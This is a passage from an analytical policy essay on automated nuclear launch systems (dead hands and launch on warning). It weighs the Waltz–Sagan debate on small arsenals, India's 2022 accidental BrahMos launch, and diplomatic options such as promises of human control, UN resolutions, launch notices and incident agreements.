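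These inputs are hard to estimate for Russia. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders felt little pressure to use their missiles before losing them. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If leaders already planned to wait, Perimeter could have prevented few mistaken launches. But waiting was practical partly because the Soviet Union had backup ways to send the launch order, including Perimeter.

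Russia's recent doctrine is some evidence that a dead hand does not remove the temptation to launch on warning. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons, without explicitly requiring that the attack be nuclear. Podvig suggests the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain and doubts that the basic procedure has changed. If Russia did move to launch on warning, false alarms would become more dangerous despite Perimeter.

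A state without early-warning satellites or good radars would get little of this benefit, because it can rarely launch on warning anyway. A dead hand would add its own risk of accidents and remove almost none of the existing risk.

### When two rivals automate

If two rivals each let a machine launch on warning, their risks of a mistaken launch add up. In the earlier example, each machine makes an average of 0.05 mistaken launches a year, so together they make 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

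The second machine also removes a chance to stop the war after the first mistake. If one state launches by mistake, the other is under real attack, but its leaders might still hold back. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they took it for an accident. The table uses an assumed 50% chance that people would answer a mistaken launch with nuclear weapons, and 100% for a machine.

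| States with automated launch | Mistaken launches per year | Nuclear exchanges per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the second state automates, mistaken launches double, but nuclear exchanges become four times as frequent.

The machines could also trigger alerts in each other before either has launched anything. For example, one might respond to a false alarm by moving missile launchers, and the other might classify the movement as preparation for an attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. The market recovered quickly, which would not be possible after a nuclear exchange. If each alert has a 20 per cent chance of causing another on the opposite side, one false alarm leads to an average of 1.25 alerts, counting the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.2)).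 If the chance is 90 per cent, the average is ten, and each alert could end in a launch. People can stop such a chain by telephoning the other side, but only if the machines act slowly enough to allow time for a call.

Two dead hands should be less prone to this. Each launches only after detecting nuclear explosions on its own territory, so a rival's alert cannot trigger it. In the earlier example, their combined risk of starting a war by mistake would be about 0.00003 a year if their failures were independent and 0.0008 if they shared a cause. But both states would probably switch their systems on in the same crisis, and a mistaken launch by one would cause real nuclear explosions for the other's sensors to detect.

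## Are small arsenals safer or more dangerous to automate?

A small arsenal is easier to control than a large one, but it would lose much of that advantage if a machine could launch it. Several small nuclear powers guard against accidents by storing warheads apart from their missiles, but a machine can launch only weapons that are assembled and ready. Political scientists have argued since the early 1980s about whether new nuclear states can handle their weapons safely, and both sides' arguments apply to automation, though neither side was writing mainly about it.

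### The optimists

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought a few weapons are enough to deter an attack if the attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he imagined a state that deploys ten real warheads and ten dummies. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of hitting each launcher had a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Adding ten identical-looking dummies would cut this to 36 per cent (0.95²⁰).

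Attackers also rarely know how many targets there are, as Christopher Clary points out in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors identified 21 nuclear facilities in Iraq, but American targeters had known of only eight when the fighting ended.

Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons because they have "every incentive to do so". A warhead that hit another country by accident would invite retaliation. He added that the United States, the Soviet Union and China had all kept control of crude early arsenals while relations between them were at their worst.

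Jordan Seng extended the optimists' case to command systems in a 1997 article, *Less Is More*. He argued that small arsenals need only simple command systems and so avoid some of the failures of large arsenals. Arithmetic supports his argument. A system with five parts has ten pairs that could interfere with each other, few enough for engineers to check every one, while a system with fifty parts has 1,225.

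Waltz's theory gives a small state little reason to automate. He set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and the weapons must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. A machine that launches on warning fails the second requirement. A dead hand could meet it, but Waltz thought that uncertainty about the response is enough to deter an attack. If he was right, a small state does not need the certainty of retaliation that a dead hand provides.

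### The pessimists

Scott Sagan replied that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real ones will do. In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book written with Waltz, he argued that military organisations have their own interests and habits. Officers may prefer buying more missiles to building better shelters for the ones they have. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not have a secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s, which Sagan attributes partly to military priorities. Routines can also leave a force that seems safe open to attack. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force ended its dawn patrols at 7.30 each morning, so Israel attacked at 7.45, when the aircraft had landed to refuel.

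A state may feel insecure because its own military has neglected to protect its weapons, and automation could make that neglect worse. Sagan points out that officers who plan to launch on warning may consider protection unnecessary. A machine expected to launch in time would give them another reason to leave the missiles exposed.

Sagan also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. Complexity lets parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Backups can make such systems more dangerous because they add parts and make faults harder to see.

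An American backup in Greenland could have produced the same evidence that a dead hand is designed to detect. The US bomber command worried that if its missile-warning radar at Thule went silent, nobody would know whether the link had failed or the Soviet Union had attacked. The base had sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, but the command also kept a B-52 circling overhead to check. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one had exploded, the radar would have gone silent and the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or the bomber command had imagined this.

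Militaries do not always learn from such dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, NORAD was told that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. Test data caused another false alarm at NORAD in 1979.

Peter Feaver shared much of this pessimism. He argued that new nuclear states would have poor safety devices, unstable politics and little time to react. He used the term *time-urgency* for how strongly a state believes it must be ready to use its weapons quickly. In a chapter of the 2022 book, Arceneaux and Feaver write that time-urgency is greatest in states with small arsenals, little territory and nuclear-armed enemies.

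### What a machine does to the advantage of being small

Having fewer weapons reduces accidents that start at a single launcher, but it does not reduce false alarms in a central machine that controls them all. To take an invented figure, suppose each launcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of firing by accident, and the central machine adds its own risk.

| Source of accidental launches | Ten launchers | 1,000 launchers |
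|---|---|---|
| Launchers only | One in 10,000 years | One in 100 years |
| Launchers, plus a machine that errs once in 1,000 years | One in 900 years | One in 91 years |
| Launchers, plus a machine that errs once in 100 years | One in 99 years | One in 50 years |

Without an automated system, the small state is 100 times less likely than the large one to launch by accident. If both states install the better system, the small state is only ten times less likely to do so. If the small state can afford only the worse system and the large state has the better one, the two are about equally likely to launch by accident.

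The small state's automated system would probably be worse. Its sensors would be poorer, and Sagan expects secret weapons programmes to get little outside scrutiny. UN inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 war thought a rifle bullet might set it off. Software can have hidden faults too, and the people who maintain it may have reasons to create them. In 1992 a programmer at a Lithuanian nuclear power plant reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

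Seng's point about simplicity still favours a small automated system, because engineers can check a short list of launch conditions. But a rule that is easy to understand can still give the wrong answer. Sagan reports that the Iraqi officers to whom Saddam Hussein delegated control of chemical and biological weapons could infer a nuclear attack on Baghdad either by seeing it or by losing all communication with the capital. On 28 January 1991, American bombs hit an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel, which had seen it in satellite data, contacted Washington about it. A simple machine that treated a huge flash or a dead telephone line as proof of nuclear attack would have been very dangerous in that war.

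Short distances leave less time to find such errors. According to Scientific American, a missile from India would reach Pakistan's capital or nuclear command posts in five to ten minutes, compared with about thirty between the United States and Russia. If alarms took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, as in the American model discussed earlier, 24 per cent would still be unresolved after five minutes and 6 per cent after ten. Neighbouring rivals start with almost no warning time, whereas the superpowers, Sagan notes, began with many hours in the age of bombers and had years of experience before warning time fell below ten minutes.

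A small arsenal also makes a small attack more believable. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. A state that keeps all its weapons at three sites cannot dismiss five missiles so easily, because they might be enough to disarm it. Its automated system would need a lower alarm threshold than a Soviet one, and so would give more false alarms.

The clearest benefit of a small arsenal is that a mistake does less damage. A mistake with ten warheads could kill millions of people, but one with a thousand could destroy several countries. Waltz wrote that the world would not end if weak states used their nuclear weapons, and he doubted that their use would draw in the superpowers. His argument is stronger for a war between two small nuclear powers than for North Korea, because its main enemy, the United States, could respond to an accidental launch with an arsenal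 many times larger.

### Which postures put weapons in officers' hands early

How a state plans to use its weapons may matter more than how many it has. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) argues that posture, rather than the spread of nuclear weapons itself, causes insecurity. Vipin Narang divides the postures of regional nuclear powers into three types.

| Posture | Plan | Examples | Pressure to release weapons early | What a machine might add |
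|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | Use the weapons to draw in a powerful outside state | South Africa in the 1980s | Low | Very little |
| Assured retaliation | Strike back after a nuclear attack | China, India | Low, if the weapons can survive | A way to send the order if the leaders are dead |
| Asymmetric escalation | Use nuclear weapons first, usually against a conventional attack | Pakistan, France in the Cold War | High | A fast launch when the enemy crosses a set line |

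An asymmetric escalation posture creates the most pressure to automate because the weapons have to be usable before a conventional attack overruns them. It would also be the most dangerous posture to automate, because the system would have to distinguish a conventional invasion from a border clash.

A state's nuclear posture does not by itself determine when its officers are able to fire. Britain plans to use its weapons late in a conflict, yet its submarine crews can launch without a code from London. Arceneaux and Feaver therefore classify states by when they give officers this ability. Britain gives it in peacetime, and France probably does too. Pakistan gives it early in a crisis, and North Korea probably would too, while China, India and Israel wait until late in a crisis.

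In a comparison of eight nuclear states, a conventionally superior enemy predicted early release of central control better than a vulnerable nuclear arsenal did. Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all faced severe conventional threats, and none of them kept central control until late in a crisis. China and India had reason to fear for their arsenals but kept tight control anyway. The sample is small and much of the evidence is thin, but the comparison still counts against the idea that a vulnerable arsenal is enough to make a government give up control, whether to officers or to a machine.

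The states that wait have physical barriers to launch as well as rules. South Africa stored each of its six bombs in two halves, in separate vaults. Pakistan is believed to keep its warheads partly disassembled in peacetime. In North Korea, a party commission reportedly holds the warheads until Kim Jong Un releases them. If so, a North Korean dead-hand system could not fire a nuclear weapon in peacetime, whatever its sensors detected. India has begun to weaken this barrier by putting some missiles in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached.

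Sagan agrees with part of the optimists' case. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the new nuclear states that kept very few weapons, stored in pieces under civilian control. He thought most safety problems would not arise until a state deployed assembled weapons. Automated launch requires assembled weapons, at least during a crisis, so a state that wanted it would have to give up the disassembled storage that both Sagan and the optimists find reassuring in small arsenals.

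### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and crashed near Mian Channu, killing nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls it almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally launched a missile at another.

India's explanation changed. Two days after the launch it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure and dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force told the Delhi High Court in 2024 that a convoy was preparing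 to move for an inspection while the missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box, and that the convoy commander had not made sure crews disconnected them.

The connection made a launch possible, but a person also had to act. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, quotes a finding that the combat crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act" of launching the missile. The published findings do not explain why the commander did so. One of the three dismissed officers has gone to court, saying the air force blamed him unfairly. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Ul Hassan, 2024) disputes that the launch was an accident, but a deliberate launch is hard to reconcile with India's public embarrassment and the dismissals.

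South Asia Times' *Indian Accidental Missile Launch into Pakistan* quotes Pakistan's military spokesman as saying that the air force detected the missile at 6.43 pm and that the missile crashed at 6.50. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* reports that senior Pakistani officers thought it was a test missile that had strayed on its way to an Indian firing range. Pakistan did not fire back, but it protested in public and later demanded a joint inquiry.

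Accounts differ on how quickly India acknowledged the launch. Businessworld's *Commanding officer others to blame for accidentally firing BrahMos missile into Pakistan* says India told Pakistan at once over a military hotline and that Pakistan had failed to detect the missile. But *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) says India took 48 hours to confirm the launch officially. Even an immediate call would have had to reach the right person within seven minutes to affect a decision made before impact.

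Optimists can point out that nothing worse happened. A missile that could have carried a nuclear warhead crossed the border, and Pakistani officers looked for an innocent explanation, as Waltz would have expected. But the timing was also lucky. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* explains that a ceasefire was holding and both countries were preoccupied with other borders. An Indian government lawyer later told the court that the launch could have led to a "situation of war", according to The Independent's *India's government says missile misfire in Pakistan could have led to war*, though he was defending the dismissals and so had a reason to stress the danger.

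Pessimists can point out that the accident happened because several trained officers let an unsafe arrangement continue, although some of them knew about it. Sagan argues that organisations tend to blame operators because firing them is easier than changing accident-prone procedures. India dismissed the operators but also promised to review its procedures, so the case fits his argument only in part. The accident happened as crews prepared to move armed launchers, which states do much more often in a crisis.

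An automated system's response would have depended on its design. A dead hand like Perimeter would not have reacted, because there was no nuclear explosion. A launch-on-warning system might have fired if its rules counted one fast missile as an attack. The officers had context that such a system might lack: the ceasefire, the nearby test range, and the oddity of starting a war with a single missile.

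How often such accidents happen is much less certain. There has been one in the 28 years since India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in five years to one in 1,100 years. If the rate is one in 28 years and the two countries spend 5 per cent of their time in crisis, an accident would fall in a crisis about once in 560 years, or once in 56 years if crises make accidents ten times as likely.

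### Facts and acceptable risk

Much of the dispute is about facts that better evidence could settle: how often missile crews make serious mistakes, whether small command systems stay simple as arsenals grow, and when governments release their weapons. The record so far is mixed, as Arceneaux and Feaver conclude. As optimists predicted, no regional nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, but several have given officers authority to fire early, which pessimists feared.

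The two camps also judge the same record by different standards. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) observes that Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Suppose both agreed that an arsenal prevents conventional wars that would kill an average of 2,000 people a year, but carries a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would kill a million. Accidents would then kill an average of 1,000 people a year, so someone who counts only average deaths would accept the arsenal. Someone who thinks no benefit justifies risking a million deaths at once would reject it, even if new evidence showed that the risk was lower, as long as it was above zero.

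Optimists and pessimists about the spread of nuclear weapons should disagree less about automating their launch. If Waltz is right that small arsenals already deter attack, automated launch would prevent few additional wars, so even an optimist would find a small risk of accident hard to justify. The exception is a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike, but Waltz thought such states would be rare because warheads are easy to hide and move.

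## What can stronger powers do to weaken the incentive?

A stronger power can try to reduce a weaker state's fear of attack, make its nuclear system safer, or persuade it to promise human control. Reducing the fear most directly weakens the incentive to automate, but requires the most from the stronger power.

### Making an attack less frightening

The simplest step is a promise not to attack the weaker state's leaders or nuclear command unless it uses nuclear weapons first. Washington made a similar promise in September 2005, when it said in a joint statement with North Korea and four other countries that it had no intention of attacking or invading the North with nuclear or conventional weapons. In 2017 the Trump administration was updating plans for a strike on the North's leaders. One president's promise does not bind the next, and Kim Jong Un has since seen the United States help Israel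 kill the supreme leader of Iran.

Restraint may also weaken deterrence. A dictator may care more about his own survival than about his country's losses, so the threat to end his rule may be what deters him. If Kim expected to survive a nuclear war, he might be more willing to start one.

But threatening Kim's life also gives him a reason to arrange retaliation that doesn't need his order. Suppose the threat lowers the yearly risk of a deliberate North Korean nuclear attack from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If he responds by building an automatic launch system that adds more than 0.1 percentage points of yearly accident risk, the threat has made his enemies less safe. These numbers are invented, and a government would struggle to estimate the real ones, but it should consider the accident risk when deciding whether to make the threat.

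A stronger power can keep most of its deterrent while giving up the part most likely to trigger automatic or delegated retaliation. Threatening to destroy Kim's government if he uses nuclear weapons gives him a reason not to use them. Planning to hit his command posts early in a conventional war is more dangerous, because such a strike could meet the condition in North Korea's 2022 law before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Giving up that plan would be hard for South Korea, whose Kill Chain strategy depends on striking first, because it would then face missiles whose commanders were alive and able to coordinate an attack.

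*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian strike in May 2025 with BrahMos cruise missiles on an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

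India and Pakistan could extend their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of the sites every January. The agreement covers reactors and fuel plants, but not command centres. Adding command centres would restrict India little in a limited war. Pakistan, however, would have to disclose where its centres are, and India could use the list to choose targets if it broke its word. Pakistan could more easily accept a promise that covered only a few sites whose locations India already knows.

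One power's promise of restraint may not be enough if the danger also comes from its partners. Su and colleagues note that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers with AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025. They also suggest that doubts about American protection could lead Japan to develop ways to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command. If American restraint increased those doubts, North Korea or China might face more threats to its command system.

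Limits on forces are more convincing than promises because they take longer to reverse. They are also harder to design, because conventional war requires the same aircraft, satellites and precision missiles that threaten a nuclear arsenal. Rules about behaviour may be more practical. Su and colleagues want nuclear states to minimise encounters under the sea, where tracking an enemy's missile submarines threatens the weapons it most expects to survive an attack. They cite an Australian, British and American test of AI for processing sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Stopping such work would reassure Beijing, but the three navies would lose information they would want in a conventional war.

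Missile defence creates a different pressure. Suppose a state has 60 warheads, its enemy can destroy 80 per cent of them in a first strike, and the enemy's interceptors can stop ten. Twelve warheads would survive the strike, and two of those would get past the interceptors.

| Warheads that reach their targets | Launched before the strike lands | Launched after it |
|---|---|---|
| No missile defence | 60 | 12 |
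| Defence that stops ten | 50 | 2 |

Launching before an attack lands gets five times as many warheads through as launching afterwards, and 25 times as many if the attacker has missile defences. Missile defence therefore strengthens the case for launch on warning more than the case for a dead hand, which can only use the missiles that survive.

From 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, a treaty limited American and Soviet (later Russian) defences against long-range missiles. A new limit would reassure Russia and China, but the United States also wants interceptors to protect itself from North Korea. A limit low enough to reassure North Korea would make the defence nearly useless against North Korean missiles. A limit that reassured Russia could be much higher, because Russia has far more warheads.

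### Making the weaker state's system safer

A stronger power that will not give up military options can still help prevent accidents. The best-known device for this is the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a warhead from detonating until someone enters a code. Horowitz thinks the easiest agreements on military AI would cover modern equivalents, meaning technologies or good practices that make a system safer without making it more capable. He concedes that it is unclear how this would work technically.

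American aid to Pakistan shows how much of such help is possible between governments that distrust each other. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help protect them. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment, training in the United States and a training centre in Pakistan.

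The administration also considered sharing permissive action links, but decided that the law did not allow it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty bars those states from helping any others to make or acquire such weapons. Pakistan also objected, because its officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable the warheads. Pakistan has said it developed its own codes.

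The programme cost about $17 million a year and probably made theft harder, though outsiders have no good measure of its effect. It did not address the fear that might lead Pakistan to automate, since guards and fences are no help if a missile strike kills the country's leaders. Some Pakistanis also feared that the United States itself would try to seize the weapons. From their point of view, teaching Americans how Pakistan protected its warheads would make the weapons easier for the United States to reach.

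Locks can even make a dead hand more attractive, because officers elsewhere or a machine must also hold the codes in case an attack kills the people in the capital who have them. A stronger power that supplied locks without helping to protect the code holders could therefore increase the incentive to automate launch.

Safer weapons may also be more usable. A government that trusts its locks may stop storing warheads apart from missiles and send assembled weapons out on trucks. Suppose it used to keep each weapon assembled for ten days a year and now keeps it assembled all year. The lock would have to make misuse on any given day 36.5 times less likely to keep the yearly risk the same. If it made misuse only ten times less likely, the yearly risk would be 3.65 times as high as before. Keeping weapons assembled also removes a physical barrier to automated launch.

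This is a reason to offer locks only to states that already keep their weapons assembled, or to tie the offer to continued separate storage, though separate storage would be hard to check. A stronger power could also limit its help to measures that do not make weapons more ready for use, such as explosives that are less likely to detonate in a fire.

Resilient communications and reserve command posts would do more to reduce the incentive, because they give a state a human alternative to the dead hand. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had an aircraft in the air carrying a general who could take command of its bombers and missiles if the commanders on the ground died. A poorer state could use a convoy of trucks or a second bunker, if the people in it stayed away from the leader and had two or three separate ways to reach the missile units. Unlike an automatic relay, those people could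 also question a report of an attack.

An enemy is unlikely to provide this help. Radios that keep working during a nuclear attack also help a country fight a conventional war, and South Korea would not want the North's command system to be harder to destroy. North Korea would not trust South Korean or American equipment. China is a more plausible source for both Pakistan and North Korea, since it has close relations with each and would suffer from a nuclear war on its border. Western governments could publish general advice on organising reserve command posts. Doing so would reveal little and need no agreement.

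### Promises of human control

States have made more progress on promises than on restraint or technical aid. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told an NPT review conference that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The statement does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, so it applies to any machine.

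The next year, the United States tried to spread the promise through a declaration on military AI that it led. The first draft included similar words, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use such weapons seem legitimate.

A "blueprint for action" from an international summit on military AI included the nuclear wording again in September 2024. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, along with the United States, Britain and France. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is also nonbinding, and it is narrower than the 2022 one because it does not cover the information used to make the decision.

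Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly in 2025. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons, while China, India and Pakistan, which also have them, did not vote against the resolution.

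The votes are poor evidence of which states want to automate nuclear command. France, Britain and the United States opposed the resolution, even though it notes the French and British promise of human control and quotes the American statement with China. The United States explained its vote against a separate resolution on military AI by warning of a "global governance regime", and it may have objected to this one for a similar reason. Egypt's delegate complained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that Mexico had given up much of its ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text neglected what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between AI's risks and its opportunities.

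Mexico had asked for very little. Its delegate, introducing the draft in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), said that it created no new mechanism or process and would not affect the budget. But the Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (April 2026) called the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

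The 2026 NPT review conference was another opportunity. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, warned in a paper submitted beforehand that AI's design flaws and biased data could lead to nuclear use. But these conferences make decisions by consensus, and Russia alone blocked the final document in 2022. The treaty is also a poor way to reach the weakest nuclear powers, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

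Later talks have dealt mainly with conventional weapons. Governments meeting at the UN in November 2026 agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons, but American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A separate body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has proposed binding limits on AI in nuclear command.

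Among the weaker powers, Pakistan has gone furthest by endorsing the 2024 blueprint. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia or North Korea as of October 2025. The closest Russia had come was a December 2024 interview in which its missile commander, Sergei Karakayev, called replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical". He was describing the state of the technology, not making a commitment. Russia's 2026 statement gives human judgement "a decisive role", which is firmer but still vague. In the debate on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected attempts to define "meaningful" human control. North Korea voted against both UN resolutions on military AI and still has a law that provides for automatic retaliation.

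### Would a promise cover a dead hand?

A state could keep some of these promises and still operate a rule-based dead hand.

| Text | States it addresses | Does it cover a dead hand without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Yes, because it covers carrying out decisions by any means |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Probably, though the subject was military AI |
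| UN resolution, paragraph 1 | All, in effect | Yes |
| UN resolution, paragraph 2 | "Nuclear-weapon States" | No |

In the first paragraph of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control over all nuclear command systems, "including" those with AI. In the second, it urges states to publish policies on human control, but only for systems that contain AI. Russia could adopt such a policy in full without changing Perimeter, if Perimeter contains no AI. North Korea could also argue that the second paragraph does not apply to it, because the paragraph is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", a term the NPT reserves for five other countries.

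Even under the broader texts, Russia could argue that a human controls Perimeter because the president switches it on and officers fire the command rockets. A stricter promise would require a person with the power to refuse to decide on a launch after an attack has begun. Perimeter would meet this requirement if the usual account of the duty officers is right, but the fully automatic version that the Soviet military reportedly rejected would not.

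Other countries could not easily check such a promise because, as Horowitz points out, they cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. Inspectors who visited the bunker might see three officers, but not whether the rockets would launch without them. To find out, they would have to trace the wiring and read the software, which would also show them how to disable the system. A state that built the system because it feared decapitation would be very unlikely to agree to that.

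Horowitz also expects the least secure states to be the least willing to sign, because they may think an automatic trigger is worth the risk. A promise is therefore easiest to get from governments that were unlikely to automate anyway, though it could still help if it calmed their rivals. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is reducing human control can be destabilising, so a credible promise from Washington could weaken the argument in Moscow or Beijing for keeping up with American automation.

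### Hotlines, notices and incidents

Hotlines do little to reduce the fear of a deliberate attack, since an attacker would also call to deny it. They help with accidents if there is time for a call and someone answers, but North Korea stopped answering its hotlines with the South in April 2023. A call also helps only if a person can still cancel the launch, so a state that automates launch loses much of the benefit.

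Advance notice of launches may be more useful, because engineers can feed it into a warning system, automated or not. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least a day's notice of long-range missile launches. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a state has 0.05 serious false alarms a year. If 40 per cent of them come from harmless launches and notices prevent three-quarters of those, the rate falls to 0.035. A machine that launched on every serious alarm would then launch by mistake about once in 29 years instead of once in 20, which is still far too often.

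Launch notifications have gaps. Norway announced its research rocket in 1995, but the warning probably never reached the Russian radar crew. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests but not cruise missile tests, so the agreement does not cover the BrahMos, the missile India fired by accident in 2022. No notification agreement would have given Pakistan warning of that launch, but including cruise missiles would at least help each side recognise a test.

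Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on encounters at sea. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other when something went wrong. A country whose drone strayed towards a missile base could then explain the error through an established channel, which matters because it is hard to show that a software fault was an accident. Horowitz says the 1972 agreement reduced the risk only mildly, and he expects the new one to work best in peacetime.

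The agreement would do more to weaken the incentive to automate if it also protected command systems. Su and colleagues suggest another model, the 1989 Soviet–American agreement on dangerous military activities, which restricted peacetime interference with the other side's command networks. A modern version could ban drones and cyberattacks from a few nuclear command networks, but the parties would have to identify those networks, and many also carry conventional orders.

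Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, because none is thought to be in service yet. Russia would probably refuse, because a ban broad enough to matter would cover Poseidon.

### How the options compare

The ratings below are judgements, and acceptance means acceptance by both sides.

| Option | Effect on the incentive | Cost to the stronger power | Chance of acceptance |
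|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to strike leaders or nuclear command first | Large if believed | Loses an option early in a war | Fair in words, poor in war plans |
| Limits on counterforce weapons and submarine tracking | Large | High | Low |
| Limits on missile defence | Moderate, mainly on launch on warning | High | Low |
| Locks and safety advice | Small, and locks alone could increase it | Low | Fair for advice, low for hardware |
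| Communications and human-run reserve posts | Moderate to large | Moderate | Low between enemies, better between partners |
| Promise of human control | Small | Low | High if vague, low if strict |
| Hotlines, launch notices and incident agreements | Small, but they reduce accidents | Low | Fair |

The measures with the largest effect are the hardest to agree on, so a stronger power may do better to offer one in exchange for a step by the weaker power. For example, the United States and South Korea could stop rehearsing strikes on North Korea's leaders if the North removed the automatic clause from its 2022 law. Each side could secretly keep its plans, but the exercises and the law are at least partly public, so each would notice if the other went back on the deal. Removing the clause would also mean that Kim no longer told his officers, in law, that an attack on the command system calls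 for an immediate nuclear strike.
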